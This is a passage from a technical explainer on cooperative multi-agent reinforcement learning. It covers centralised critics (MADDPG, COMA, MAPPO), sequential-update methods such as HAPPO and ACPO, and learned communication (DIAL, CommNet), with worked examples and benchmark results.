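MADDPG handles continuous actions such as motor torques. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, use actors that output one definite action, a_i = μ_i(o_i), from the agent's latest observation o_i. The gradient follows the critic's slope:

∇J_i = E[ ∇μ_i(o_i) × ∂Q_i(x, a_1, …, a_n)/∂a_i ]

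Here x contains all the observations and, optionally, the state. Suppose two robots push a crate and do best when their forces add up to 1, so that Q = −(a_1 + a_2 − 1)². If they push with forces of 0.2 and 0.5, the slope of Q with respect to a_1 is −2 × (0.7 − 1) = 0.6, so the first robot's actor learns to push harder.

Training works much like deep Q-learning. The agents act with some random noise added and store every step in a replay buffer, which held a million steps in the original experiments. For a batch of stored steps, each critic learns the target

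y = r_i + γ Q_i⁻(x′, μ_1⁻(o_1′), …, μ_n⁻(o_n′))

where the minus signs mark target networks that move 1% of the way towards the current ones at each update. Each actor then follows its critic's slope. The teammates' actions in that slope come from the buffer, so they may be ones the teammates no longer take. FACMAC, a later method, recomputes them with the current policies.

Old data remain usable because the next state depends on the current state and the joint action, regardless of which policies chose that action. A critic that receives every agent's action therefore learns from transition rules that don't change as the teammates learn. This holds exactly only if x includes the state or enough history to substitute for it.

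A team with a single reward needs only one critic. For this case, *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also drops the learned models of teammates' policies that MADDPG can use, since the trainer already has those policies.

Lowe and colleagues tested a task in which a speaker observes which of three landmarks is the target and a listener has to go there. MADDPG's listener reached the target 84.0% of the time, compared with 32.0% for the best method that trained each agent separately. With separate training, the speaker repeated one message and the listener moved to the middle of the landmarks.

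They also argue that policy gradients get noisier as teams grow. In their example, N agents each choose 0 or 1 at random and are rewarded only if they all choose the same number. They claim that the chance of a single sample's gradient estimate pointing in the right direction shrinks as 0.5ᴺ. The example fails as printed, because the pulls towards all 0 and all 1 cancel and the true gradient is zero. It works if the agents are rewarded only when they all choose 1. Ten agents would then get a useful sample once in 1,024 attempts on average.

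### COMA: comparing an action with the agent's alternatives

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, address the credit problem directly. Their critic estimates Q for the joint action, and each agent's actor learns from its own advantage:

A_i(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ π_i(b | h_i) Q(s, a with agent i's action replaced by b)

The sum over agent i's possible actions b is called the counterfactual baseline. It is the average value the team would get if agent i drew its action again while the other agents' actions stayed fixed.

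Suppose an agent's two actions are worth 4 and 0, given the other agents' actions, and it picks them with probabilities 0.25 and 0.75. The baseline is 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 0 = 1, so the advantages are 3 and −1. Their average, weighted by the same probabilities, is zero.

The baseline matters more when teammates do well. If their work adds 100 to both values, the actions are worth 104 and 100. With a softmax policy, each sample changes the first action's score by the training signal times 0.75 if the agent chose that action, or times −0.25 if it chose the other. Training on the raw values therefore changes the score by +78 in a quarter of samples and −25 in the rest. The advantages are still 3 and −1, so COMA changes it by +2.25 or +0.25. Both methods average +0.75 per sample, but estimating that average from raw values takes far more samples.

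Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the average gradient because the baseline doesn't depend on which action the agent took. An agent's action probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero, and they still do when all are multiplied by the same baseline. An older approach, difference rewards, compares the team's reward with the reward it would have received if the agent had taken a default action, but someone has to choose that default, and the comparison usually needs extra simulation.

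COMA doesn't remove relative overgeneralisation. In the running payoff game, with both agents choosing at random, A has an advantage of 13.33 when the partner plays A and −8 when the partner plays B or C, which averages −0.89. B and C each average +0.44, so both agents learn to avoid A.

Foerster and colleagues tested the method on four small StarCraft battles in which each unit could see only as far as it could shoot. They ran each method 35 times, and the table gives the mean win rates in percent. The independent critics came in two forms, and the table shows the better one for each map.

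| Battle | COMA | Central critic that learns V(s) | Independent critics | Hand-coded rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 87 | 83 | 56 | 35 |
| 5 marines | 81 | 67 | 63 | 66 |
| 5 wraiths | 82 | 65 | 57 | 70 |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 47 | 36 | 27 | 63 |

The central critics beat the independent ones on every map, which is good evidence that pooled information can help. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the independent critics shared most of their layers with the actors, while the central critics had their own network. On the mixed battle, COMA also lost to a rule that runs into range and attacks one enemy at a time.

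### MAPPO and independent PPO

MAPPO returns to the basic loop and adds PPO's limit on each policy update. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) use a policy network that reads local observations and a value network that can also read global information. Agents of the same kind share both networks.

PPO plays a batch of episodes, computes an advantage for every step and then trains on the batch several times before discarding it. The advantage usually combines the current δ with later ones:

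A_t = δ_t + (γλ) δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

A λ near 1 relies more on the rewards that followed, and a λ near 0 relies more on the critic. Let ρ be the new probability of the chosen action divided by its probability when the data came in. Each actor maximises

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where clip keeps ρ between the two limits. Take ε = 0.2 and an advantage of 2. Once ρ reaches 1.2, the objective stays at 2.4 however much more likely the action becomes, so the gradient vanishes. With an advantage of −1, it goes flat once ρ falls to 0.8. If an update has moved the probability the wrong way, the minimum picks the unclipped term, so the gradient can still pull it back.

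Independent PPO (IPPO) follows the same procedure with a critic that reads only one agent's local observations. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, train every agent on the team reward and share weights among the actors and among the critics. Removing clipping from both the policy and value updates made the method perform poorly on all six maps they examined, and a lower learning rate didn't restore performance. They suggest that clipping protects agents from sudden changes in their teammates' behaviour, which would explain the result, but they didn't measure those changes.

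The name IPPO now covers more than one algorithm. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) gives every agent its own policy network, value network and individual reward. Agents in that version share nothing, whereas those in the original share weights, which makes it CTDE under the broad definition. Comparisons of published IPPO scores need to account for which version was used.

### Why a joint critic gives the same average gradient

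*Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) questioned whether a critic with more information trains better actors, which MADDPG and COMA had made seem obvious. The group extended the analysis in a 2023 journal paper, *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Both papers assume that the critics have already learned the exact values of the current policies.

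Their main result concerns critics that read histories. A local critic learns Q_i(h_i, a_i), the team's expected reward given one agent's own history and action. This equals the joint value averaged over everything that agent can't observe:

Q_i(h_i, a_i) = E[ Q(h, a) | h_i, a_i ]

The other factor in agent i's gradient, ∇ log π_i(a_i | h_i), depends only on h_i and a_i, so averaging the product over teammates' histories and actions gives the same result as averaging Q first. The expected gradient is therefore the same with a local critic, which learns the averaged Q, as with a joint critic, where the averaging happens over the actor's updates.

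In the climbing game, the first agent's three actions earn average rewards of −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67 when its partner acts at random, so its average update favours the third action with either critic. In 50 runs per method, actors trained with either critic settled on a pair of actions with a reward of 5, while a single controller for both agents found the best pair, with a reward of 11.

The 2021 proof cuts histories to a fixed length so that the process has a steady state. The journal version weights each history by its discounted number of visits instead, so it also covers full histories.

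### Why a joint critic can be noisier

Equal averages can hide very different samples. The journal paper proves that the gradient computed with the joint Q has at least as much variance as the one computed with the local Q. Up to a constant, the excess is

E[ Var( Q(h, a) | h_i, a_i ) × |∇ log π_i(a_i | h_i)|² ]

which is never negative. It grows with how much the joint value changes as the teammates' actions and histories vary.

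The paper gives a small game for each source of variation. In the first, two agents make breakfast, one choosing the food and the other the drink. Cereal with milk earns a reward of 3, pickles with vodka earns 1, and the other pairs earn 0. If the partner chooses its drink at random, a local critic always scores cereal at 1.5. A joint critic scores it at 3 or 0 depending on the drink, so the score has a variance of 2.25. In 40 runs per method, the joint critic's scores for cereal still varied more than the local critic's late in training.

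In the other game, each agent observes a random bit and picks a bit. The team earns 10 if both agents pick the bit the other observed, −10 if neither does, and 0 otherwise. Neither agent can do better than guess, and a local critic gives every action a value of 0. The joint critic gives a value of 10 a quarter of the time, −10 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 50.

The proof compares gradients weighted by exact Q values, which limits how well it applies to MAPPO. Most implementations, including the paper's own pseudocode, learn V and use the sampled reward. In the breakfast game with random choices, both versions of V equal the average payoff of 1, so both critics give δ = r − 1 and the same noise.

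In other tasks, a joint V can reduce the noise. Suppose the team will receive either 100 or nothing, with equal chances, whatever anyone does, and one agent observes which it will be. A joint V uses that observation to subtract the luck completely. The other agent's local V stays at 50, so its updates swing by 50 in either direction. The variance theorem therefore doesn't show that MAPPO's updates are noisier than IPPO's.

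### Why a critic that reads only the state can be wrong

The true state is compact and easy to learn from, so COMA and many later methods give the critic only the state. But the actors choose actions based on their histories, and the state doesn't include what the agents have found out. The gradient is correct in general only if averaging the state values over the states possible after a history gives that history's value. It often doesn't, because two histories can lead to the same probabilities over states, and therefore the same average state value, but have different values because the agents behave differently afterwards.

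Lyu and colleagues illustrate this with Dec-Tiger, a two-agent version of the tiger problem. When the agents listen, the team receives a reward of −2, and each agent hears the tiger behind the correct door 85% of the time. The team receives +20 if both agents open the safe door, −50 if both open the tiger's door, and −100 if they open different doors. In the example, each agent listens twice and then opens the door that seems safer, or a random door if it has heard the tiger once on each side.

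Opening after two rounds of listening earns −12.175 on average, mostly because the agents sometimes pick different doors. Listening at the start is therefore worth −2 − 2 − 12.175 = −16.175. A state critic's input doesn't include how many times the agents have listened. Across the visits to a state, two of every three choices are to listen, so the critic's value for listening is that of agents that listen three times on average, which is −6 − 12.175 = −18.175.

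The error gets much larger once the agents have some information about where the tiger is. Suppose both have heard it on the left twice. If they listen once more and then open the right-hand door, they can expect to earn about 17.9. The paper gives 19.93, which leaves out the penalty for listening. The state critic still values listening at −18.175, in both states and after any history, so it can't reward the agents for having gathered information.

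The second illustration in the paper's appendix is incorrect. It compares the two gradients for an agent that has heard the tiger on the left twice and opens the right door, and reports average values of −0.854 with histories and 4.465 with states. But opening a door ends the episode, so the state value is just the reward, and the paper's tables give about −0.87 for both. The general proof doesn't depend on this number.

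A critic that uses the state can also add variance to the policy gradient. Suppose a client is equally likely to want coffee or tea, and a barista who doesn't know which earns 1 for the right drink and −1 for the wrong one. Serving tea is worth 0 given what the barista knows, but a state critic values it at 1 or −1 depending on what the client wants, so its values have a variance of 1. When a state critic is unbiased, its gradient has at least as much variance as that of a critic that uses the joint history.

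### Giving the critic both

A critic that reads both the joint history and the state, Q(h, s, a), avoids the bias. Its average over the states possible after h is exactly Q(h, a), because the history still distinguishes agents that have listened from agents that haven't. With exact values, the variance of the Q-weighted gradient is highest for this critic, lower for one that reads only the joint history, and lowest for a local critic.

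The same averaging argument applies to a critic that takes only the state and the history of the agent it is training. Averaging over the states that are possible given that agent's history gives the agent's local value, so the expected policy gradient is correct. The critic's input is also smaller because it leaves out the teammates' histories. MAPPO's critics on StarCraft are close to this design, since they combine global information with one agent's local information, but they also need the agent's memory if the task requires remembering.

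### What happened in experiments

The journal paper compared these critics on matrix games, Dec-Tiger, grid worlds, navigation tasks and StarCraft battles, usually with 20 runs per method. Local and joint-history critics performed almost identically on most tasks, as expected from their equal gradients.

Where the joint and local critics performed differently, the local critic usually did better. In Dec-Tiger, the actors with a joint critic stopped listening and opened an agreed door at once, which earns (20 − 50)/2 = −15 on average. In a maze that two agents have to clean, both agents with a joint critic took the longer path instead of splitting up. In a game where agents must catch a moving target together, the joint critic fell behind as the grid grew from 6 × 6 to 12 × 12. Lyu and colleagues attribute these failures to gradient variance. That fits their theory, but a joint critic's larger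 inputs also make it harder to train, and these comparisons don't separate the two causes.

The joint critic didn't help with coordination traps either. In a box-pushing task, two agents earn 100 for moving a heavy box to a far target and 10 for a near one. Actors with local and joint-history critics settled for the near target. Those with a state critic found the better one, because the critic's bias happened to help. In a recycling task, the agents didn't learn to collect the large items that need two of them with any of the critics.

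The argument for giving a critic pooled information is that it makes the values easier to learn. A local critic's estimates go out of date as the teammates learn, while a joint critic can use the teammates' actions and the state to keep its estimates current. The theory leaves out this difficulty because it assumes exact critics. Lyu and colleagues accept this point and recommend a critic that reads both state and history for unfamiliar tasks, despite its higher theoretical variance. In predator-prey, with three viewing ranges, this critic clearly beat critics that read only the state or only the history, especially late in training.

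State critics also do well on popular benchmarks. When Lyu and colleagues ran COMA with three kinds of critic on five StarCraft battles, the state critic performed best on most of them. Units in these battles observe everything within a fixed range, and distant units rarely affect what they should do next, so an agent loses little by ignoring its history and the state critic's bias is small. A good score on such a map is therefore weak evidence that a state critic will work for a team that has to search, listen or remember.

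The format of the critic's input can also matter. Yu and colleagues tested two versions of MAPPO's critic input on 23 StarCraft maps, one of which removed features that appeared in both the global and the local parts. The median win rates were within about three percentage points of each other on 21 maps, and the shorter input had the higher rate on the other two. In a battle of 27 marines against 30, it won 93.8% of games, compared with 85.9% for the longer input. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z the rates were 84.4% and 63.3%, but the results varied too much across the six seeds to be conclusive.

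### A rule for choosing the critic's inputs

| The task | What the critic should read |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar, or agents must gather and remember information, with a small team | The state and the joint history |
| The same, with a large team | The state and the history of the agent being trained |
| Each agent's latest observation is nearly enough to act well | The state alone, compared against one of the inputs above |
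| No record of the state, or agents that seldom depend on one another | Each agent's own history |

The second row follows from the averaging argument, not from a test of that design on large teams. For the third row, a useful check is to train the actors with and without memory. If the actors without memory do as well, a state critic probably has little bias. Equal scores can also mean that the actors with memory didn't learn to use it, so the check is more convincing on a task where a hand-written policy with memory can be used to measure how much memory helps.

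Duplicate features should be removed from the critic's input before its network is enlarged. If the agents keep settling on a safe but poor joint action, changing the critic's inputs is unlikely to help, since even an exact critic gives action A the lowest average value in the running example. The exploration and reward changes that help value methods escape a coordination trap are better to try first.

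## Updating the agents one after another

MAPPO and most other actor-critic methods update all the actors at the same time. Each actor learns from data that the team's old policies produced, so its update doesn't account for how its teammates are about to change. If the steps are large, changes that would each help the team on their own can hurt it when combined.

### Two improvements that add up to a loss

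Suppose two agents each choose whether to stay or switch. The team earns 0 if both stay, 1 if exactly one switches, and −1 if both do. If both stay, each would gain 1 by switching alone. When they update at the same time, both switch and the team falls to −1. Each would then gain 2 by going back alone, so both go back. The team alternates between 0 and −1 and never earns 1.

If the agents update in turn, agent 1 switches and the team earns 1. Agent 2 then stays, because switching too would lower the team's reward to −1.

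Simultaneous updates can lower the team's reward even when there is a limit on how far each agent moves. Kuba and colleagues use a game with reward a_1 × a_2, in which the agents draw their actions from normal distributions with means of −0.25 and 0.25. The limit lets each mean move by up to 1. Agent 1 raises its mean to 0.75 because agent 2's actions are positive on average, while agent 2 lowers its mean to −0.75 because agent 1's are negative. The average reward drops from −0.06 to −0.56. If agent 2 waits for agent 1's new policy, it raises its mean to 1.25 instead, and the average reward is 0.94. Simultaneous updates are safe when the steps are small enough and the gradients exact, because together they follow the gradient of the team's reward.

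### Splitting the team's advantage into a chain

Sequential methods rest on an identity called the advantage decomposition lemma. The joint advantage A(s, a) is how much better joint action a is than the team's average in state s. Put the agents in any order and let them commit to their actions one at a time. Then

A(s, a) = A_1(s, a_1) + A_2(s, a_1, a_2) + … + A_n(s, a_1, …, a_n)

The term A_2 is the extra value of agent 2 taking a_2 once agent 1 has committed to a_1, while the later agents still follow their policies. Each term is the team's average value after one more agent commits to an action, minus its average value before. When the terms are added, the intermediate averages cancel, leaving the value of the full joint action minus the team's average. The lemma holds for any joint value function, whereas VDN and QMIX can represent only some of them.

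In the stay-or-switch game, agent 1's switch adds 1 and agent 2's switch after it subtracts 2, for a total of −1.

If every agent in turn chooses an action with a positive term, the joint action beats the team's average. A joint action can also beat the average when one of its terms is negative. In the running payoff game (8 if both agents play A, −12 if only one does, 0 otherwise), two agents acting at random average −4.44. Agent 1's choice of A has a term of −0.89, and agent 2's choice of A after it has a term of 13.33. Their total of 12.44 is the highest in the game, but to reach it agent 1 must first choose an action that is worse than average.

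### HATRPO and HAPPO

Kuba and colleagues turn the lemma into two algorithms, HATRPO and HAPPO. The letters HA stand for "heterogeneous-agent", since each agent normally has its own network. TRPO is the predecessor of PPO and limits each policy's KL divergence from the old one, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. One round of either algorithm runs as follows:

1. The team plays a batch of episodes, and a critic helps to estimate the joint advantage Â at every step.
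2. The algorithm draws a random order of the agents.
3. The agent that comes first updates its policy using Â.
4. For the next agent, the algorithm multiplies Â at each step by the new probability of the previous agent's recorded action divided by its old probability.
5. The remaining agents update in the same way, each with the ratios of all its predecessors multiplied together.

The ratios let each agent respond to its predecessors' new policies without new data. In the stay-or-switch game, suppose each agent switches with probability 0.2. Switching is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and staying 0.2, so either agent's update would raise its probability of switching. Agent 1 updates first and raises its probability to 0.4. The steps on which it switched are now weighted by 0.4/0.2 = 2, and the others by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. For agent 2, switching is now worth 0.8 × 0.75 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.2 and staying 0.4,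 so its update lowers its probability of switching.

HATRPO keeps the average KL divergence below a threshold and shrinks any step that exceeds it or fails to improve the objective. HAPPO clips the updating agent's own probability ratio, as PPO does, but not the product of the ratios of the agents updated before it. With 12 agents whose ratios each reach 1.2, the last agent's data are weighted by 1.2¹¹, or about 7.4. If each ratio is 0.8, the weight is about 0.09. Later agents in large teams therefore get noisier updates.

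Sharing weights interferes with this procedure, because updating one agent also changes teammates that haven't been updated yet. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving monotonic optimization in heterogeneous multi-agent reinforcement learning*, show that even sharing only within groups of agents corrupts the ratios. *Multi-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimisation* (2025) modifies a different part of HATRPO, limiting the change in the joint policy rather than in each agent's policy separately.

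### What the proofs guarantee

The proofs concern an idealised algorithm in which each agent maximises L − C × KL. Here L is the agent's expected advantage given its predecessors' new policies, summed over discounted visits to states, and KL is the largest divergence in any state. The constant is C = 4γ max|A| / (1 − γ)². Kuba and colleagues prove that the team's return J satisfies

J(new) ≥ J(old) + Σ_m (L_m − C × KL_m)

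An agent can make its own term zero by keeping its old policy, so the largest term it can achieve is never negative and the return never falls from one round to the next. Kuba and colleagues also prove that every limit point, meaning a joint policy that the sequence keeps coming back arbitrarily close to, is a Nash equilibrium. This result requires the random order, which gives every agent a chance to update first against its teammates' current policies. Training therefore can't settle where any agent could still gain by changing alone.

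The penalty allows only tiny steps. With γ = 0.99 and a largest advantage of 1, C is 39,600. An agent that chooses between two actions with equal probability could raise the probability of one of them to at most about 50.1% in one round. The neural versions take larger steps and also drop most of the other assumptions.

| The proofs assume | HATRPO and HAPPO with neural networks |
|---|---|
| Finitely many states and actions, with separate probabilities for each state | Networks, in which training on one state changes the policy in others |
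| Every agent sees the full state | Local observations, sometimes with a recurrent memory |
| Exact advantages | Estimates from sampled episodes and a learned critic |
| Each agent finds the exact maximum | One approximate step (HATRPO) or a few gradient steps (HAPPO) |
| A penalty on the largest change in any state | A limit on the average change, or clipping |
| A minimum probability for every action | No fixed minimum |
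| A random order in which every permutation can occur | The same |

Applied papers sometimes invoke the guarantee in settings it doesn't cover. *Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization for Power Distribution System Restoration* (2025) says HAPPO's sequential updates support steady improvement, although its actors receive only local observations.

### A guaranteed limit worth 0

Even the idealised algorithm can end far below the team optimum. The running payoff game has one step, so γ is 0, the penalty disappears and each agent moves straight to its best response. Suppose both agents start at random and agent 1 updates first. Against a random partner, A averages −5.33 and B averages −4, so agent 1 moves to B. Agent 2 now gets −12 for A and 0 for B, so it also moves to B. The team's return rises from −4.44 to −4 and then to 0, apart from a small loss due to the minimum probabilities.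 Both theorems hold, because the return never fell and (B, B) is a Nash equilibrium, but the team does not reach the optimal return of 8.

The random update order can decide the outcome. Suppose agent 1 plays A with probability 0.5 and agent 2 with probability 0.3, and that A is the better choice for an agent only if its partner plays A more than 3/8 of the time. If agent 1 updates first, it drops A because 0.3 is below 3/8, and the team ends up earning 0. If agent 2 updates first, it commits to A because 0.5 is above 3/8, agent 1 follows, and the team earns 8. Running several seeds therefore matters for these methods too.

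### A family of methods and its results

*Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhong, Kuba and colleagues, 2023) extends the proofs to a family of algorithms. Each one has a penalty for moving away from the current policy, a region around that policy in which the new one must stay, and a distribution over states to train on. If these meet mild conditions, the return never falls and converges to that of a Nash equilibrium. HAPPO's clipping counts as such a penalty, so the guarantee covers its objective directly, but only if the advantages and the maximisation are exact and every agent sees the full state.

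The family also includes HAA2C, which does not limit the size of each policy update, and HADDPG and HATD3, which learn from a replay buffer. HADDPG and HATD3 give the critic the new actions of the agents that have already updated, instead of their recorded actions.

In Google Research Football, HAPPO scored in 88.1% of hard counterattacks, compared with 77.4% for MAPPO and 3.2% for QMIX. On an easier passing task, HAPPO and MAPPO both scored about 77% of the time. On a simulated humanoid whose 17 joints are separate agents, HAPPO learned to walk, while MAPPO learned nothing useful.

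These comparisons don't isolate the effect of updating in turn, because MAPPO shared one network among the agents and HAPPO didn't. A fairer test used tasks for two robotic hands, where MAPPO also had separate networks. HAPPO achieved higher returns on all three tasks, with three seeds each.

Updating agents one after another loses most of its advantage when the agents are alike. Of five SMACv2 maps, QMIX had the highest median win rate on three, and MAPPO and HATRPO on one each. With ten Zerg units against eleven, MAPPO won 29.7% of battles, HATRPO 19.3% and HAPPO 16.2%. HATRPO did better than HAPPO on 10 of the 15 StarCraft maps, old and new.

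### Generating the actions in sequence

HATRPO and HAPPO train the agents in sequence, but the agents still act simultaneously and independently. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is A Sequence Modeling Problem* (Wen, Kuba and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Multi-Agent Transformer, which also chooses the agents' actions in sequence, much as language models generate words, and uses the same type of network. An encoder processes all the agents' observations, and a decoder then produces each agent's action from the encoded observations and the actions already chosen.

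In the running payoff game, the decoder can learn to answer A with A and B with B. Once it answers A with A more than 60% of the time, agent 1's A is worth more than 0 and becomes the better opening choice. The search takes little computation because the decoder chooses for one agent at a time instead of comparing joint actions. Training is also faster than HAPPO's because the actions are already recorded, so the network can train on all the agents' choices at once. Wen and colleagues report better results than MAPPO and HAPPO on StarCraft, football, simulated robots and robotic hands.

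The order becomes a design choice, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, since early agents influence later ones but not the reverse.

This model's execution isn't decentralised, because its encoder reads every agent's observation and its decoder also needs the actions that earlier agents sampled. According to *ACPO*, a version with decentralised policies exists, but it keeps the joint encoder.

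Two methods combine a central decision with separate actors. *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Optimization* (2025) trains a central policy that chooses the agents' actions in sequence, and uses it to teach decentralised actors. The main weakness of distillation is that students may be unable to copy their teacher, so the method keeps the central policy close to the actors. All the actors can update at once, and the return provably never falls in the tabular case. *HCPO* (2025) adds a "conductor" that picks one of K signals in each state. The conductor updates first, then the agents update in turn for each signal, and the return again provably never falls. Agents that act alone can use the signal only if each can work it out from its own observations.

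### ACPO: passing on probabilities instead of actions

ACPO also treats a simultaneous decision as a sequence, but each agent takes its predecessors' action probabilities as input instead of their actions. If all agents see the state, agent 2 can run a copy of agent 1's policy and compute these probabilities without receiving a message.

Write φ_i for agent i's action probabilities. With three agents, the critics form a chain, and their errors are

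δ_1 = γ′V_2(s, φ_1) − V_1(s)
δ_2 = γ′V_3(s, φ_1, φ_2) − V_2(s, φ_1)
δ_3 = r + γ′V_1(s′) − V_3(s, φ_1, φ_2)

where γ′ is the cube root of γ, so three links discount as much as one step. Each agent's advantage adds up the errors from its own link onwards, with later ones counting for less. All the agents then make a PPO update at the same time, using only their own probability ratios, which avoids HAPPO's long products.

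*ACPO* proves two results for teams that see the full state. The gradient of the team's return splits exactly into one term per agent, and a tabular version that alternates between evaluating and improving the policies reaches the team optimum. In the paper's example game, the team receives a reward of 5, 10 or 20 if both agents choose A, B or C respectively, and −20 if they differ. Under ACPO, starting from (A, A), agent 2 first learns to match whatever agent 1 does, and agent 1 then picks C. Agents that update in turn stay at (A, A), though HASPI, a sequential method that rewards randomness, found C at one strength of that reward and stayed at A at a lower one.

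The result doesn't make Dec-POMDPs easy to solve, because the proof relies on a shared state from which every agent can compute the whole team's plan, much as a central controller would. When observations are private, ACPO's agents can only estimate their predecessors' probabilities, and the proof no longer applies.

The PPO version also departs from the exact gradient because it leaves out how a change in one agent's probabilities affects later agents through their inputs. In the running game with random agents, only that effect could favour A, because A has the lower average when agent 2's response stays fixed. The tabular guarantee therefore gives little reason to expect the PPO version to escape this trap.

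Its experimental results are good all the same. In a simulated warehouse where robots fetch shelves, ACPO beat MAPPO, HAPPO and HATRPO on every task over ten seeds, and its lead was largest with 8 and 12 robots. It used MAPPO's settings without further tuning. When the agents received the probabilities but used ordinary advantages, they did about as well as MAPPO, so the chained critics seem to be what helps. The results on SMACv2 are closer. These are mean returns over five seeds:

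| Battle | ACPO | HAPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss, 5 against 5 | 16.98 | 15.93 | 16.53 |
| Zerg, 5 against 5 | 12.82 | 11.81 | 14.33 |
| Protoss, 10 against 11 | 15.23 | 13.39 | 14.53 |
| Terran, 10 against 11 | 13.98 | 10.57 | 13.50 |
| Zerg, 10 against 11 | 13.52 | 10.77 | 14.61 |

ACPO's standard errors range from 0.3 to 1.4, so its small leads over QMIX could be due to chance. Its lead over HAPPO in the larger battles is more convincing.

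Zhong and colleagues concluded that the extra computing time of sequential updates isn't a concern. The training times that *ACPO* reports for the warehouse, on one graphics card, suggest otherwise for larger teams:

| Agents | MAPPO | ACPO | HAPPO | HATRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 hours | 14 hours | 16 hours | 18 hours |
| 4 | 6 hours | 19 hours | 32 hours | 30 hours |
| 8 | 13 hours | 20 hours | 66 hours | 59 hours |
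| 12 | 16 hours | 23 hours | 82 hours | 90 hours |

HAPPO is a reasonable choice for a handful of agents with different bodies or jobs. With eight or more similar agents, it makes sense to start with MAPPO, which takes less compute. ACPO is worth trying if the agents keep interfering with one another.

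## Letting agents exchange messages when they act

Training can improve how an agent uses its observations, but it can't supply a fact that only a teammate has observed. In the game where agent 1 has to name a colour that only agent 2 has seen, agent 1 can only guess, and earns 0.5 points on average if red and blue are equally likely. A one-bit message from agent 2 raises this to 1 if it arrives before agent 1 has to answer.

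A designer can choose among three arrangements for execution:

| Arrangement | What each agent acts on | What the link must provide | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | Its own history | Nothing | Nothing changes |
| Limited messages | Its own history and the messages it receives | A fixed capacity per step and a known delay | The agent acts on missing or old inputs |
| Full sharing | Everyone's history | Every observation, delivered to every agent before anyone acts | The agents no longer hold the same information, so their choices may not fit together |

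"Decentralised" means something weaker in each row. In *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning*, Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2026) write the limited case as π_i(a_i | h_i, m_−i), where m_−i denotes the messages from agent i's teammates. With full sharing, every agent can run its own copy of one central controller, so only the computation is decentralised.

### DIAL: training through the channel

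Sending a message brings no benefit until another agent has learned to use it, so agents struggle to discover a shared code by trial and error. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) gives a small example. Two agents each observe a random bit. Agent 1 sends one bit, agent 2 acts, and the reward is +1 or −1 depending on whether the two observed bits and the action add up to an even number. Until agent 2 has learned to use the message, both possible messages lead to an average reward of 0, so agent 1 has no reason to prefer either.

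Their first algorithm, RIAL, treats the message as an extra action and learns its value by Q-learning, so it runs into exactly this problem. DIAL, the alternative, connects the agents' networks directly during training:

1. The sender's network outputs a real number m alongside its action values.
2. The trainer adds random noise to m and squashes the result into the range from 0 to 1.
3. The receiver's network takes that result as an input at the next step. The gradient of its Q-learning error flows back through the channel and adjusts the sender's weights.
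4. After training, the sender transmits 1 if m is positive and 0 otherwise.

Without the noise, a network could encode information in the decimals of m, which rounding would destroy. The noise makes values in the middle of the range unreliable, which pushes m towards the two extremes. With a standard deviation of about 2, the channel carries roughly one bit. In the two-bit example, the sender's gradient depends on what agent 2 observed and did, so the updates no longer cancel.

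The main test was a riddle in which a warden takes one randomly chosen prisoner each day to a room with a light switch. The prisoner can flip the switch or announce that everyone has visited the room. A true announcement earns 1 and a false one −1. With three prisoners, both RIAL and DIAL found the optimal policy within 5,000 episodes and far outperformed agents without messages. DIAL with shared weights learned fastest. It also did best with four prisoners, while RIAL with separate networks did no better than agents without messages.

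In another task, two agents each see a handwritten digit and send each other one bit per step. At the fifth step, each must name the other's digit. Four bits arrive in time, giving 16 possible codes for the ten digits. DIAL learned such a code, but RIAL failed. Foerster and colleagues present these gains mostly as learning curves, and the tasks are small, but the comparison with RIAL isolates the value of passing gradients between agents quite well.

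### CommNet: averaging what the others hold

Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, dropped the one-bit limit. In CommNet, each of J agents has a hidden state h_j, the vector of numbers inside its network, and receives the average of its teammates' states:

c_j = (1/(J − 1)) Σ h_k, summed over all agents k other than j

The network then computes a new h_j from the old h_j and c_j. Agents usually complete two such rounds before each action. The average has the same size regardless of the number of agents, so cars can enter and leave a junction without any change to the network. But averaging loses the information about who sent what. For example, teammates holding 4 and 9 produce the same 6.5 as teammates holding 6 and 7.

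In a lever game, five agents drawn from a pool of 500 each pull one of five levers, and the score is the share of levers that at least one agent pulls. Each agent knows only its own number. CommNet scored 0.94 with reinforcement learning, compared with 0.59 for the same network without messages. That baseline is weak, because agents pulling levers at random would score 1 − (4/5)⁵, or about 0.67, on average. CommNet therefore beat chance by 0.27, less than its 0.35 lead over the baseline.

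The traffic junction became a standard test. Up to ten cars cross a junction on a 14 × 14 grid, each seeing only the cells around it, and a run fails if any cars collide. Messages cut the failure rate from 20.6% to 2.2% with a simple feedforward network, and from 9.4% to 1.6% with an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. On a harder map with four connected junctions, the rate fell only from 26.9% to 22.5%.

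### TarMAC: weighting messages by relevance

TarMAC replaces the plain average with attention, a weighting that the network learns. Das, Gervet and colleagues (2018), in *TarMAC*, have each agent broadcast a message in two parts. The signature k_i describes whom the message suits, and the value v_i is its content. Each receiver j produces a query q_j and computes

α_ji = softmax( q_j · k_i / √d )
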